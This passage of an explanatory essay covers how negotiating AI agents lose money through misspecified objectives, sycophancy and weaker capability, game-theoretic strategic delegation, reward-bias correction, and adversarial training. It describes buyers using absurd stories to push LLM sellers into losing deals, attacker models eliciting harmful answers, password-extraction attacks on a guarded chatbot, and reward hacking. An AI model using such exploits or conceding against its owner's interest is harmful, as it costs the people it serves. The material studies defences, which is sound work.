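| Seller | Negotiations that ended in a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

All three models came out in 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about their successors. The loss rates are also averages over many strategies, whereas a real counterpart would reuse the ones that worked. If a strategy that beat GPT-5 once usually beats it again, an adaptive buyer could profit from most of its negotiations, even though the average is only 1 in 200. The rates alone don't show whether this is the case or whether the successes were mostly luck, in which case repeating the strategies would gain little.

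Huang and colleagues hypothesise that the strategies work because safety training covers mainly the tricks that people fall for. Human judgements shape a model's training, and human testers then look for attacks they can imagine, so a model would get little practice at resisting arguments that anyone would find ridiculous. Their hypothesis resembles the explanation that KataGo has trouble with rings of stones because it fails to generalise.

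The results count against the simplest version of a pleasing objective. A seller with a fixed bonus of 1.50 per customer would accept 2.50 whether or not the buyer told a story. In the experiments, sellers often resisted plain demands and emotional appeals but accepted the same low prices when the buyer presented them as part of a strange story.

False beliefs are not a full explanation either. Even if a treaty really did cap the price at 2, or the buyer really could pay only 3, a seller whose beans were worth 4 should have kept them. Accepting these offers also requires a mistake in reasoning or a training objective that favours reaching agreement. Huang and colleagues lean towards a mixture, in which a helpful model that has not learned how to respond to the story goes along with it. Qwen3-4B's high loss rate suggests that capability matters too, although the three models come from different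 developers and differ in more than size.

### When a weaker model negotiates

A buyer or seller can also lose money simply because their agent is less capable. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. An agent interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, then bargained for them without further help. Anthropic ran four versions at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

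For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

These agents had no instructions to exploit one another and the market was friendly, so the losses show how much money a weaker model can cost its user even without a hostile counterpart or an obvious error in the objective. The two models may also differ in how strongly their training favours agreement, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of capability, but random assignment rules out differences between the people as the cause.

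The people on the losing side did not seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals about as fair as Opus's, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 was even. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. An owner who judges an agent by whether its deals look reasonable could miss a steady loss, whatever the cause.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. This is at most weak evidence that eagerness to please wasn't costing the agents money, because instructions may not override what a model learned in training, and a study of only 69 people could easily have missed a small effect.

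### Whether helpfulness training is to blame

Anthropic's suspicion is common. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes that training on human feedback makes language models too agreeable to bargain well, which could explain why some concede too early. Some recent evidence complicates this explanation.

A model may become eager to please before it is trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, validated the user in 18.9 percent of its answers to open-ended questions before supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and in 80.9 percent afterwards. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, lowered the share slightly, to 75.6 percent. If a shopkeeping model became eager to please in the same way, correcting the raters' bias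 would leave most of the problem in place, and the developer would need to change the example answers.

Giving in can also be a sign that a model cannot find the answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) had users insist that a model was wrong. On difficult puzzles, models conceded in 35.5 percent of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, but in only 3.5 percent when they could. A tendency to please users would apply to both kinds of puzzle, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as having no solution to defend. A shopkeeping agent that has lost track of its costs is in a similar position when a customer insists that a price is too high. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that the company's agent is very good at a single task but becomes overwhelmed by a hundred requests at once.

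Bargaining experiments also support the idea that the reward matters. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer on the economic results of its deals and tested it against hostile sellers. The buyer kept 0.501 of the available surplus from an insulting seller, more than three times as much as the most capable reasoning models. Against a seller that refused nearly every offer, it kept 0.133, more than eight times as much as any other model. But practice at haggling could again explain the difference.

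Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most accommodating buyer kept the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. By conceding quickly, it revealed how much it was willing to pay and gave the seller a reason to hold out.

The researchers then trained two smaller Qwen3 models to bargain, first by having them imitate good negotiations. This roughly doubled the share of surplus the models kept, though they closed fewer deals. The second stage used reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, with a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. The models closed more deals again but lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this decline to the reward. The training method also changed between the stages, but lack of practice can't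 explain the decline, because the second stage gave the models more practice.

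## When a distorted objective helps its owner

An agent with the wrong objective can sometimes earn its owner more, on the true objective, than an agent with the right one. This happens when rivals respond to the agent's behaviour by giving way. For example, if one firm's agent keeps producing a lot, its competitor may find it best to produce less.

### A bonus for output

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each has an agent that decides how much to produce. If they produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by

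$$12 - q_1 - q_2.$$

Economists call this market a *Cournot duopoly*. Firm 1's profit is $q_1$ times this margin, which is highest when $q_1 = (12-q_2)/2$, and firm 2 follows the same rule. If both agents maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

Now suppose that firm 1's training objective adds a bonus of $b$ for every unit. Its agent produces $(12+b-q_2)/2$, while firm 2's agent responds as before. Solving the two equations gives

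$$q_1 = 4 + \frac{2b}{3}, \qquad q_2 = 4 - \frac{b}{3},$$

and firm 1's true profit, which leaves out the bonus, is

$$\left(4+\frac{2b}{3}\right)\left(4-\frac{b}{3}\right) = 16 + \frac{4b}{3} - \frac{2b^2}{9}.$$

| Bonus per unit | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 keeps producing 4 | Outputs once firm 2 adjusts | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (a penalty) | 13.75 | 2 and 5 | 10 | 25 |
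| 0 | 16 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 13.75 | 6 and 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 and 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | −4.25 | 10 and 1 | 10 | 1 |

Firm 1 does best with a bonus of 3, which gives it a profit of 18, its Stackelberg value. An agent that maximised profit could not keep to an output of 6, because once firm 2 had cut back to 3, it would earn more by producing 4.5. With the bonus, 6 is the output that maximises the agent's objective when firm 2 produces 3. Any bonus between 0 and 6 raises firm 1's profit compared with no bonus, and a larger one lowers it.

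As long as firm 2 keeps producing 4, a bonus of 3 and a penalty of 3 each reduce firm 1's profit by 2.25. When firm 2 adjusts its output, the bonus raises firm 1's profit and the penalty reduces it by more than 2.25, so only the penalty lets firm 2 exploit firm 1.

### Strategic delegation

An owner can deliberately set a bonus that gives a manager a misspecified objective. In 1985 John Vickers showed that a firm can gain by handing its decisions to a manager who does not simply maximise profit, which economists call *strategic delegation*.

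The rival's owner can do the same. If the two bonuses are $b_1$ and $b_2$, firm 1's profit is

$$\frac{(12+2b_1-b_2)(12-b_1-b_2)}{9},$$

which is highest when $b_1 = (12-b_2)/4$. If both owners choose this way, each sets a bonus of 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52. The table gives firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2: no bonus | Firm 2: bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
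| **Firm 1: no bonus** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1: bonus of 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by using the bonus, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither used it. Customers benefit because the firms sell more at a lower price.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms compete on price instead of quantity, an owner gains by penalizing its agent for sales rather than rewarding them. Suppose two firms share a market of eight units and charge $p_1$ and $p_2$ more than cost, with firm 1 selling $4-p_1+p_2$ units and firm 2 the rest. With no bonus or penalty, each firm charges 4 above cost and earns 16. If firm 1's agent gets a bonus of 3 per sale, it lowers its markup to 2, firm 2 responds by lowering its own to 3, and firm 1 earns 10. If the agent instead pays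 a penalty of 3 per sale, it raises its markup to 6, firm 2 responds by raising its own to 5, and the firms earn 18 and 25 respectively.

If both owners choose their penalties strategically, each sets 4. Both prices rise to 8 and both firms earn 32, at their customers' expense. The example exaggerates the gain because these customers never stop buying. Sklivas (1987) similarly concluded that delegation makes firms that compete on quantity behave more like firms in perfect competition, and firms that compete on price behave more like a cartel.

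The best distortion also depends on what the owner knows when setting it. Fershtman and Judd found that in quantity competition, owners distort their managers' incentives less when costs are uncertain and more when the two firms' costs are correlated.

### Distortions that survive competition

One might expect competition to eliminate agents that do not maximise profit. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue that it generally will not. They split the effect of a small distortion into two parts, which for the first small bonus in the duopoly are

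$$\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_1}\cdot\frac{dq_1}{db} + \frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial q_2}\cdot\frac{dq_2}{db} = 0\cdot\frac{2}{3} + (-4)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{4}{3},$$

where $\pi_1$ is firm 1's true profit. The first part is the direct cost of choosing the wrong output. It is zero because the undistorted agent was already at its best output, and profit is flat around a maximum. The second part is the effect of the rival's response, which does not vanish. A bonus of 0.3 would cost firm 1 about 0.02 if firm 2 did not react, and brings in about 0.38 when it does.

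Heifetz and colleagues prove that the second part is nonzero in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions, including altruism, spite and overconfidence. If a little altruism lowers an agent's true profit, a little spite raises it, and vice versa. So if people copy the agents that earn the most true profit, the population will not settle on pure profit maximisers, because an agent with a slight distortion in the right direction would earn more.

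The theorem covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as outputs or prices, and can see each other's objectives. "Almost every" also excludes zero-sum games. In those games, the rival's equilibrium choice is already the one that hurts the agent most, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the agent's payoff. Larger distortions do not help either if the rival is a no-regret learner with correct payoffs, because such a learner secures its minimax value.

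### Whether rivals can see the distortion

Firm 2 cuts its output only if it expects firm 1 to produce more. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied this condition in a 2007 model where players recognise a rival's preferences with some probability. If that probability is zero, agents that maximise their true payoff are stable, because a distortion changes only the agent's own behaviour.

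The duopoly gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose firm 2 recognises firm 1's bonus with probability $\phi$ and otherwise produces 4, as it would against an ordinary rival, and firm 1 cannot tell which has happened. If firm 1 produces $4+x$, its average profit is

$$16 + 2\phi x - \left(1-\frac{\phi}{2}\right)x^2.$$

For any $\phi$ above zero, a small enough increase in output benefits the owner, but the gain may be negligible. When $\phi$ is 0.1, the best possible gain is about 0.01, compared with 2 when recognition is certain. A bonus of 3 benefits the owner only if firm 2 recognises it more than about 61 percent of the time.

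The stability of an equilibrium can depend more on how clearly players see a rival's preferences than on how often they see them. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any player who switches strategy alone does worse, can become unstable even if players only rarely get a signal that fully reveals a rival's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that these equilibria stay stable if the signals are almost uninformative, however often players receive them.

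Moderate noise need not remove the advantage. Heifetz and colleagues analyse a duopoly in which each firm sees the other's bonus with a random error of limited size. The margin for firm 1 is $12-q_1-kq_2$, where $k$ measures how strongly the rival's output affects it. Under selection for true profit, the population settles on a bonus of

$$\frac{12k^2}{4+2k-k^2}.$$

For $k=0.5$, the bonus is about 0.63. As $k$ approaches 1, it approaches 2.4, the same bonus that two strategic owners would choose. At $k=0$, the firms do not affect each other, and the bonus is zero.

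### Misstating goals to a learning agent

When the same agents meet repeatedly, a rival does not have to see an agent's objective directly. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) consider people who each have a no-regret learner play for them, and ask whether an owner should tell the learner their true goals.

One of their games is the duopolies' quantity contest in different units. An owner who understates the firm's costs by 3 per unit in effect gives the agent a bonus of 3 per unit. The agent produces more, and the rival's agent learns from the resulting prices and quantities to produce less. Average play approaches the equilibrium of the game with the stated costs, so if only one owner lies, that owner earns 18. If both lie strategically, each understates costs by 2.4 per unit and earns 11.52.

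Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any linear two-firm market of this kind, strategic misstatement never leaves either firm better off than honesty if both stay in business. A firm with much lower costs can sometimes gain by driving the other out. Honesty is stable only if one firm would produce nothing anyway, or if neither firm has any costs to understate.

Misstatement can also pay when players have to randomise. In this variant of matching pennies, the row player's payoff comes first:

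| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

When both owners report their payoffs honestly, the row agent plays Top two-thirds of the time, the column agent plays Left 40 percent of the time, and they earn averages of 1/5 and 1/3, respectively. Suppose the row owner now reports the prize of 2 as 1. The column agent shifts to playing Left half the time, which makes the row agent indifferent under its new payoffs. The row agent's mix stays the same because it depends on the column player's payoffs. At that mix, Left is better for the row owner, so the owner's true average rises to 1/3.

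The gain disappears if the column owner also misstates. In equilibrium, the row owner reports the 2 as 3, the column owner reports the 3 as 1/3, and they again earn 1/5 and 1/3, respectively. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-action game of this type. The row owner gains by understating the prize against an honest rival but overstates it against one who also misstates, so the best direction to misstate can depend on what the rival owner does.

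### Agents with a wrong model of the market

A mistaken belief about the market can have the same effect as a bonus. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies a large population of agents with a correct model of the world, joined by a few with a wrong one. Agents play games in random pairs and can tell which group a rival belongs to. They use the results to estimate whatever their model leaves open. A wrong model *invades* if its holders, while still rare, earn more than the other agents.

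In their duopoly, the newcomers are wrong about how much each extra unit lowers the price. The true figure is 1, but they believe it is $r$, and they estimate the general level of demand from the prices they see. An agent with this belief expands until the margin on one more unit equals the revenue it expects to lose on its existing units, which is $rq_1$. It sees the actual margin, so

$$12 - q_1 - q_2 = rq_1.$$

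A rival with the right model produces $(12-q_1)/2$, which gives

$$q_1 = \frac{12}{1+2r}.$$

An agent that believes $r=1/2$ therefore produces 6 and earns 18. One that believes $r=1/4$ produces 8 and earns 16, the same as with the right model. One that believes $r=2$ produces 2.4 and earns 11.52.

The newcomer never sees a price that contradicts its mistaken belief. When $r$ is 1/2, the firms produce 9 units in total and the true margin is 3. The newcomer has concluded that the margin is $7.5 - (q_1+q_2)/2$, which also gives 3. If it had considered other slopes, it could have learned the right one, and would then have earned the same as everyone else.

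He and Libgober also show that some wrong models can invade only if they learn from data. In one example, agents face two games equally often and must infer from the results which one they are playing. Agents with the right model succeed at most 30 percent of the time in the first game and 40 percent in the second, so they average at most 35 percent. The best commitments would succeed 30 and 50 percent of the time, but they require different actions in the two games. An agent with a single fixed belief about its payoffs cannot make both commitments and averages at most 32.5 percent.

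A model with an "illusion of control" averages 40 percent. Agents with this model believe that their results depend only on their own action. For each game, the model lists the success rate of every action after a rational rival has responded to it. The agent infers from its results which list fits and picks the best action on that list. It therefore makes the best commitment without thinking about the rival. If agents can tell from their results which game they are playing, a model of this kind can invade whenever the correct model earns less than the Stackelberg value in at least one game.

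Learning can also reverse the effect of an error. In *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), an earlier version of the work, firms receive private signals about demand, and the newcomers overestimate how closely a rival's signal matches their own. They earn more than firms with the right model if they have to infer from prices how strongly output affects the price, but less if they know that effect from the start.

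The number of agents that share an error matters too. In an investment game from He and Libgober's paper, with illustrative figures filled in, the payoffs are:

| | Invest little | Invest a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest little** | 2, 2 | 3, 0.5 |
| **Invest a lot** | 0.5, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Investing little always gives the individual a higher payoff, and agents with the right model do so. The newcomers overestimate how much investments reinforce each other. While they are rare, they invest a lot against everyone and earn only 0.5 from most rivals. When they are common, they learn mainly from games with each other, where investment is higher, and this makes their estimate less exaggerated. They then invest a lot only with their own kind and earn 2.5, while an agent with the right model gets 2. A trial with a few copies of such an agent would therefore be misleading about how a large number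 would do.

These advantages depend on rivals responding to the agent. He and Libgober find that no wrong model can invade when the other party's actions do not affect the agent's payoff. The same is true in a single game if rivals cannot tell agents with the wrong model from agents with the right one, because both then face the same behaviour and those with the right model choose the best response to it.

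### Helpful and exploitable distortions

The same distortion can help its owner in one market and hurt it in another. Giving weight to a competitor's profit helps a firm only where the competitor responds by raising its price. Suppose training makes firm 1's agent count 60 percent of firm 2's profit as its own. This hurts firm 1 in the quantity game, where the agent produces 2 units, firm 2 expands to 5, and firm 1 earns 10. It helps in the price game, where the agent charges 6, firm 2 raises its price to 5, and firm 1 earns 18.

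In bargaining, a distorted objective helps the owner only if it makes the seller tougher. A bonus for satisfied customers does the opposite. If the training objective instead subtracted 2 from the seller's reward for every sale of goods that cost the seller 4, the seller would refuse any price below 6, so a buyer who values the goods at 8 could no longer bargain the price down to 4. But the tougher seller would lose every customer who values the goods between 4 and 6, so an owner with many such customers could still earn less overall.

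For the distortion to help, the rival also has to reduce its output. If firm 2's agent has a bonus of 3 as well, both firms produce 5 units and earn 10, less than if neither had a bonus. An owner who chose the distortion can respond by reducing it, and can also choose its direction and announce it to rivals. An owner who does not know about an error can do none of this, which suggests that accidental errors should rarely help.

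### Whether accidental errors can help

In a market like the duopoly, a small accidental bonus that is as likely to be positive as negative helps its owner about half the time. But accidental errors still reduce profit on average. Firm 1 earns 18 with a bonus of 3 and 10 with a penalty of 3, so if the two are equally likely, it earns 14 on average, compared with 16 without an error. Large errors are also less likely to help. If the accidental bonus follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6, it helps only about 34 percent of the time.

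Errors in training objectives also tend to be biased, often towards pleasing customers, which lowers the price the agent gets. The same bias might raise profits in price competition if it also made the agent considerate towards competitors. However, none of these studies tested this with trained agents, and such a reward usually applies to a firm's dealings with its customers.

An owner could select for a helpful error without knowing why it helps. If they tried many agents in the real market and kept the most profitable, they would tend to keep the ones with a useful bonus. A developer who tested agents against a fixed rival would discard those agents. Against a firm that always produces 4, the agent with a bonus of 3 earns 13.75 and the undistorted agent earns 16, even though the agent with the bonus would earn more against a rival that adapts.

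An accidental error does more harm if the rival can choose where to compete. If the error acts as a bonus of 3 in one market and a penalty of 3 in another, the rival will enter the second, where it earns 25, rather than the first, where it would earn 9.

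## Making an agent harder to exploit

An owner who doesn't want to rely on an error in the training objective being helpful can remove it by correcting the objective. The owner can also leave the error in place and change how the agent plays or learns, train it against attackers, or limit what it may give away.

### Correcting the reward

The direct remedy for a biased reward model is to find the feature it overrates and remove that feature's effect from the score. For example, if the reward rises by $g$ for each extra word, a developer can subtract $g$ times the answer's word count, but the corrected reward can still produce a worse agent.

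Even an accurate correction to one bias in a reward model can expose a second bias that the first had been cancelling. Suppose half of an agent's answers are long and cautious and half are short and confident. The reward model overrates length by 0.5 and confidence by 0.5, so both kinds of answer score the same and training doesn't change their shares. If the developer removes the length bias completely, confident answers score 0.5 more than cautious ones. With $\tau = 0.1$, training then multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 148, which raises the share of confident answers from 50 to 99 percent.

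*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named after this effect, in which removing one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto another. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a public reward model, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
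| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

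Substitution also gives a counterpart a new way to exploit the agent. Suppose the shop's developer removes the ratings bonus from the training objective but keeps the bonus for closing sales. Complaining no longer works, so the buyer learns to threaten to leave instead.

Audits of reward models usually score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditor knows every answer's true reward. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit answers the same and varies only the policy from which training starts. In the example above, if the agent's short answers had been as cautious as its long ones, the same correction would not have made it more confident, but the audit result would have been the same.

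The researchers therefore recommend optimising against the corrected reward and examining the resulting answers. A developer can do this with a short training run or with best-of-N sampling, from at least two different starting models. The developer should measure length, confidence and sycophancy as well as true performance. The bias could still move to a feature that the test doesn't measure. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

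They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But an agent chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts from one standard test, the four newest reward models all tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

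### Caution about uncertain rewards

If a developer can't tell which parts of a reward are wrong, the agent can be cautious about all the parts that might be. An early method of this kind is *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The agent treats the reward it was given, $\tilde r$, as evidence about the true objective $r^*$. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that would work well in the situations $M$ they had in mind, and applies Bayes' rule:

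$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r, M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M)\,P(r^*).$$

Suppose the shop's designer had only quiet customers in mind. Rewarding profit alone and rewarding profit plus stars both lead the agent to charge those customers full price, so the designer's choice between them is no evidence about which one reflects the true objective. When a customer complains, a discount scores 20 less than full price under profit alone and 20 more under profit plus stars. An agent that takes full price as its default and avoids the worst case will refuse the discount. If the discount were its default, the same rule would make it give the discount, so the designer still has to choose the default well.

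Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement as a simpler sign that a reward may be wrong. The agent trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, and several annotators rate the rewards. If $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ the spread among the networks and $\sigma_h$ the spread among the annotators, the agent picks the action with the highest

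$$\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}.$$

With the weights used in the experiments, an action with an estimated value of 8 and spreads of 1 and 2 scores 2, so the agent prefers an action with a guaranteed value of 3. The formula only works for positive values, because an uncertain loss of 8 would score −2 and look better than a guaranteed loss of 3.

Singha tested the method on small grids with a goal and some "trap" squares, which gave the agent a reward although the true objective penalised them. On the largest grid, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6 percent compared with a standard learner. The smallest grid shows which parts of the method mattered:

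| Agent | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but ignores them | 13.5 |
| Discounts for disagreement among annotators only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement among networks only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | about 0 |

Training took two to three times the resources needed for a single network. The gain in true performance is harder to judge. On the smallest grid, the cautious agent's true return averaged −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner, but an agent that wandered for all 40 steps, at a penalty of 0.1 each, would also score −4.0.

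The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to detect. One annotator's ratings were five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement was highest where the reward was wrong. Biases that raters share don't produce disagreement. If every rater prefers an answer that agrees with the user, $\sigma_h$ is zero and the agent applies no discount. The method is therefore weakest against the systematic errors that a counterpart can exploit. Singha adds that an attacker could manipulate the agent by adding noise to the feedback, for example to steer it away from a good action.

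### The price of minimax play

Minimax play stops others from profiting from an agent's predictability, but it can lose more than necessary against weaker opponents. The guard with correct values covers site 1 on 40 percent of nights and loses 2.4 a night to any thief. If it covered site 2 every night instead, it would lose only 2.0 a night to a thief who attacks at random, and 0.4 to a clumsy thief who attacks site 1 one night in ten. Against the clumsy thief, minimax play would therefore lose the owner an extra 2 a night.

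Whether this is worth paying depends on how likely the thief is to adapt. Suppose the thief adapts with probability $x$ and otherwise attacks at random. If the guard covers site 1 with probability $p$, up to 0.4, the average loss is

$$(1-x)(2+p) + 4x(1-p).$$

Raising $p$ increases the loss when $x$ is below 0.2 and reduces it when $x$ is above 0.2. The owner should therefore choose minimax play if the chance of meeting an adaptive thief is more than one in five, and otherwise cover site 2 every night.

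An agent that plays minimax can still be exploited if it computes its strategy from the wrong payoffs. With swapped values, the guard still loses 3.6 to a thief who adapts. Minimax play also gives a seller little guidance. Because a buyer can always walk away, the most a seller can guarantee is a profit of zero, which it can do either by refusing every offer or by accepting any price that covers its cost.

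### Training against attackers

Adversarial training looks for an agent's weaknesses and trains them away:

1. Freeze the agent and train an attacker against it.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on a mixture of games against it and ordinary practice games.
3. Repeat both steps, with each side continuing from where it left off.
4. Test the finished agent against a new attacker that took no part in the training.

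The last step matters because an agent may learn to stop particular attackers without becoming robust in general. Tseng and colleagues ran this loop on KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, the agent played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The agent soon won more than 95 percent of its games against each attacker it had trained on.

The ring positions that KataGo's developer added to its training were a cheaper method. At first only 0.08 percent of practice games started from them, and later a few tenths of a percent. The table shows how well attackers did against each version, including the vision transformer, after training specifically to beat it:

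| Defence | Agent's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The transformer's attacker used more compute than the transformer because it built on an earlier attacker, while the transformer itself had trained only briefly.)

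The nine-round agent had some protection. A separate attacker, trained with 5 percent of the agent's compute, won 81 percent of games when the agent used 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent when the agent used 4,096. The hardening also made the agent weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the hardened version. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the agent to resist them.

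A beatable agent may still not be worth attacking if the attack costs more than it earns. The separate attacker took 1,401 days of computing on one graphics processor, which would cost about $34,000 at an assumed rent of $1 an hour. Someone who gained $20 from each win would need almost 1,700 wins to recover that. But once somebody has found an attack, others can copy it, and a human expert reproduced several of these attacks by hand.

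Tseng and colleagues suggest two further approaches that they did not test. One is to keep updating the agent while attackers try to learn its weaknesses, although a counterpart may then be able to steer what the agent learns. The other is to train with methods that aim directly for an equilibrium. One such method has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree $10^{175}$ times as large as that of Go.

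Later experiments have applied the same loop to language models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), an attacker model learned to write prompts that elicit harmful answers while a defender model learned to resist them. Against three existing attack methods that adapt to their target, the trained defender held up better than models trained in other ways, especially when the attacks were in readable language, which the training had focused on. Because a failure here meant giving a harmful answer, the result doesn't show how well such training would protect a negotiating agent from bad deals.

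*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) used language models to write both attacks and defences for Gandalf, a puzzle in which a chatbot guards a password. The method rejected any defence that stopped the chatbot from answering innocent questions, because a chatbot that refuses everything is useless even if it keeps the password safe. Within ten rounds of revision, none of the attacks tested could extract the password. However, those attacks had been written to beat the puzzle's original defences and did not adapt to the new ones. Similarly, KataGo could easily learn to stop known attackers but lost to new ones.

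Adversarial training doesn't correct a wrong objective either, because the agent measures its losses by that objective. If the guard with swapped values trains against thieves until further training brings no improvement, it covers site 1 on 60 percent of nights, which is the policy that loses 3.6. The thieves can still help the owner find the error if the owner records the true value of what they take.

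### When attackers sabotage themselves

In a zero-sum game, an attacker that tries to minimise the agent's reward also maximises its own. In a cooperative game, it can simply refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. It occurs in the following small game, similar to one they use, where both players receive the number shown:

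| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The agent chooses the row. An attacker told to minimise the agent's reward always plays E, which gives the agent −1 whichever row it chooses, so the agent learns nothing. A player who wanted a high score would never play E, because C and D always score higher.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow the attacker only *rational* policies, those that are a best response to at least one thing its partner might do. This rules out E. If the agent always plays A, the attacker can still play D, because D is the best response to B. An agent that plays A with probability $p$ gets $p$ against C and $1-p$ against D, so the most it can guarantee itself is 0.5, by playing A and B equally often. But it then gets only 0.5 with a partner who has learned to play C, while an agent that always played A would get 1.

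A developer can't easily check whether a neural network's policy is a best response to some other policy. *Rational policy gradient* avoids this check by giving the attacker a practice partner called a *manipulator*. The attacker tries only to score well with the manipulator, not to hurt the agent, so it learns a rational policy. The manipulator chooses its play so that the attacker learns a policy that works badly with the agent. In the game above, the manipulator plays B, so the attacker learns D.

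Each update has four steps:

1. A copy of the attacker takes one or more learning steps towards scoring well with the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays with the agent.
3. The manipulator adjusts its policy to make the agent's score in that game lower, taking into account how its own play changed what the copy learned. This is opponent shaping, as in LOLA.
4. The real attacker takes a learning step with the manipulator.

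If the agent is also learning, it trains to score well with the attacker. The attacker plays a small share of its practice games with the agent, so that it can't lower the agent's score merely by being unprepared for how the agent plays. After training, the developer discards the attacker.

In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent trained only with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy but 4.6 with an attacker found by this method. The agent's learned strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, whereas the attacker moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise was also reasonable, but neither cook gave way, so they blocked each other.

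Another test used a game in which two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. One attack minimised the agent's score, subject to the rationality condition. Another, called maximising regret, searched for behaviour that a different agent could work with well but the agent under attack could not.

| How the agent trained | Score in training | Under the score-minimising attack | Under the regret attack |
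|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with a manipulator | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Ordinary adversarial training failed completely because the attacker stopped collecting coins. The top row shows that one attack can reveal a serious weakness that another does not. Adding manipulators made one of the team's algorithms about three times slower. The researchers have not proved that their method always finds rational policies.

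Robustness to a rational attacker also doesn't make an agent hard to exploit. In experiments with the game of chicken, both the ordinary and the rational attacker always went straight, and the agent learned to swerve. Swerving avoids the crash, but any counterpart who knows the agent will swerve can go straight every time.

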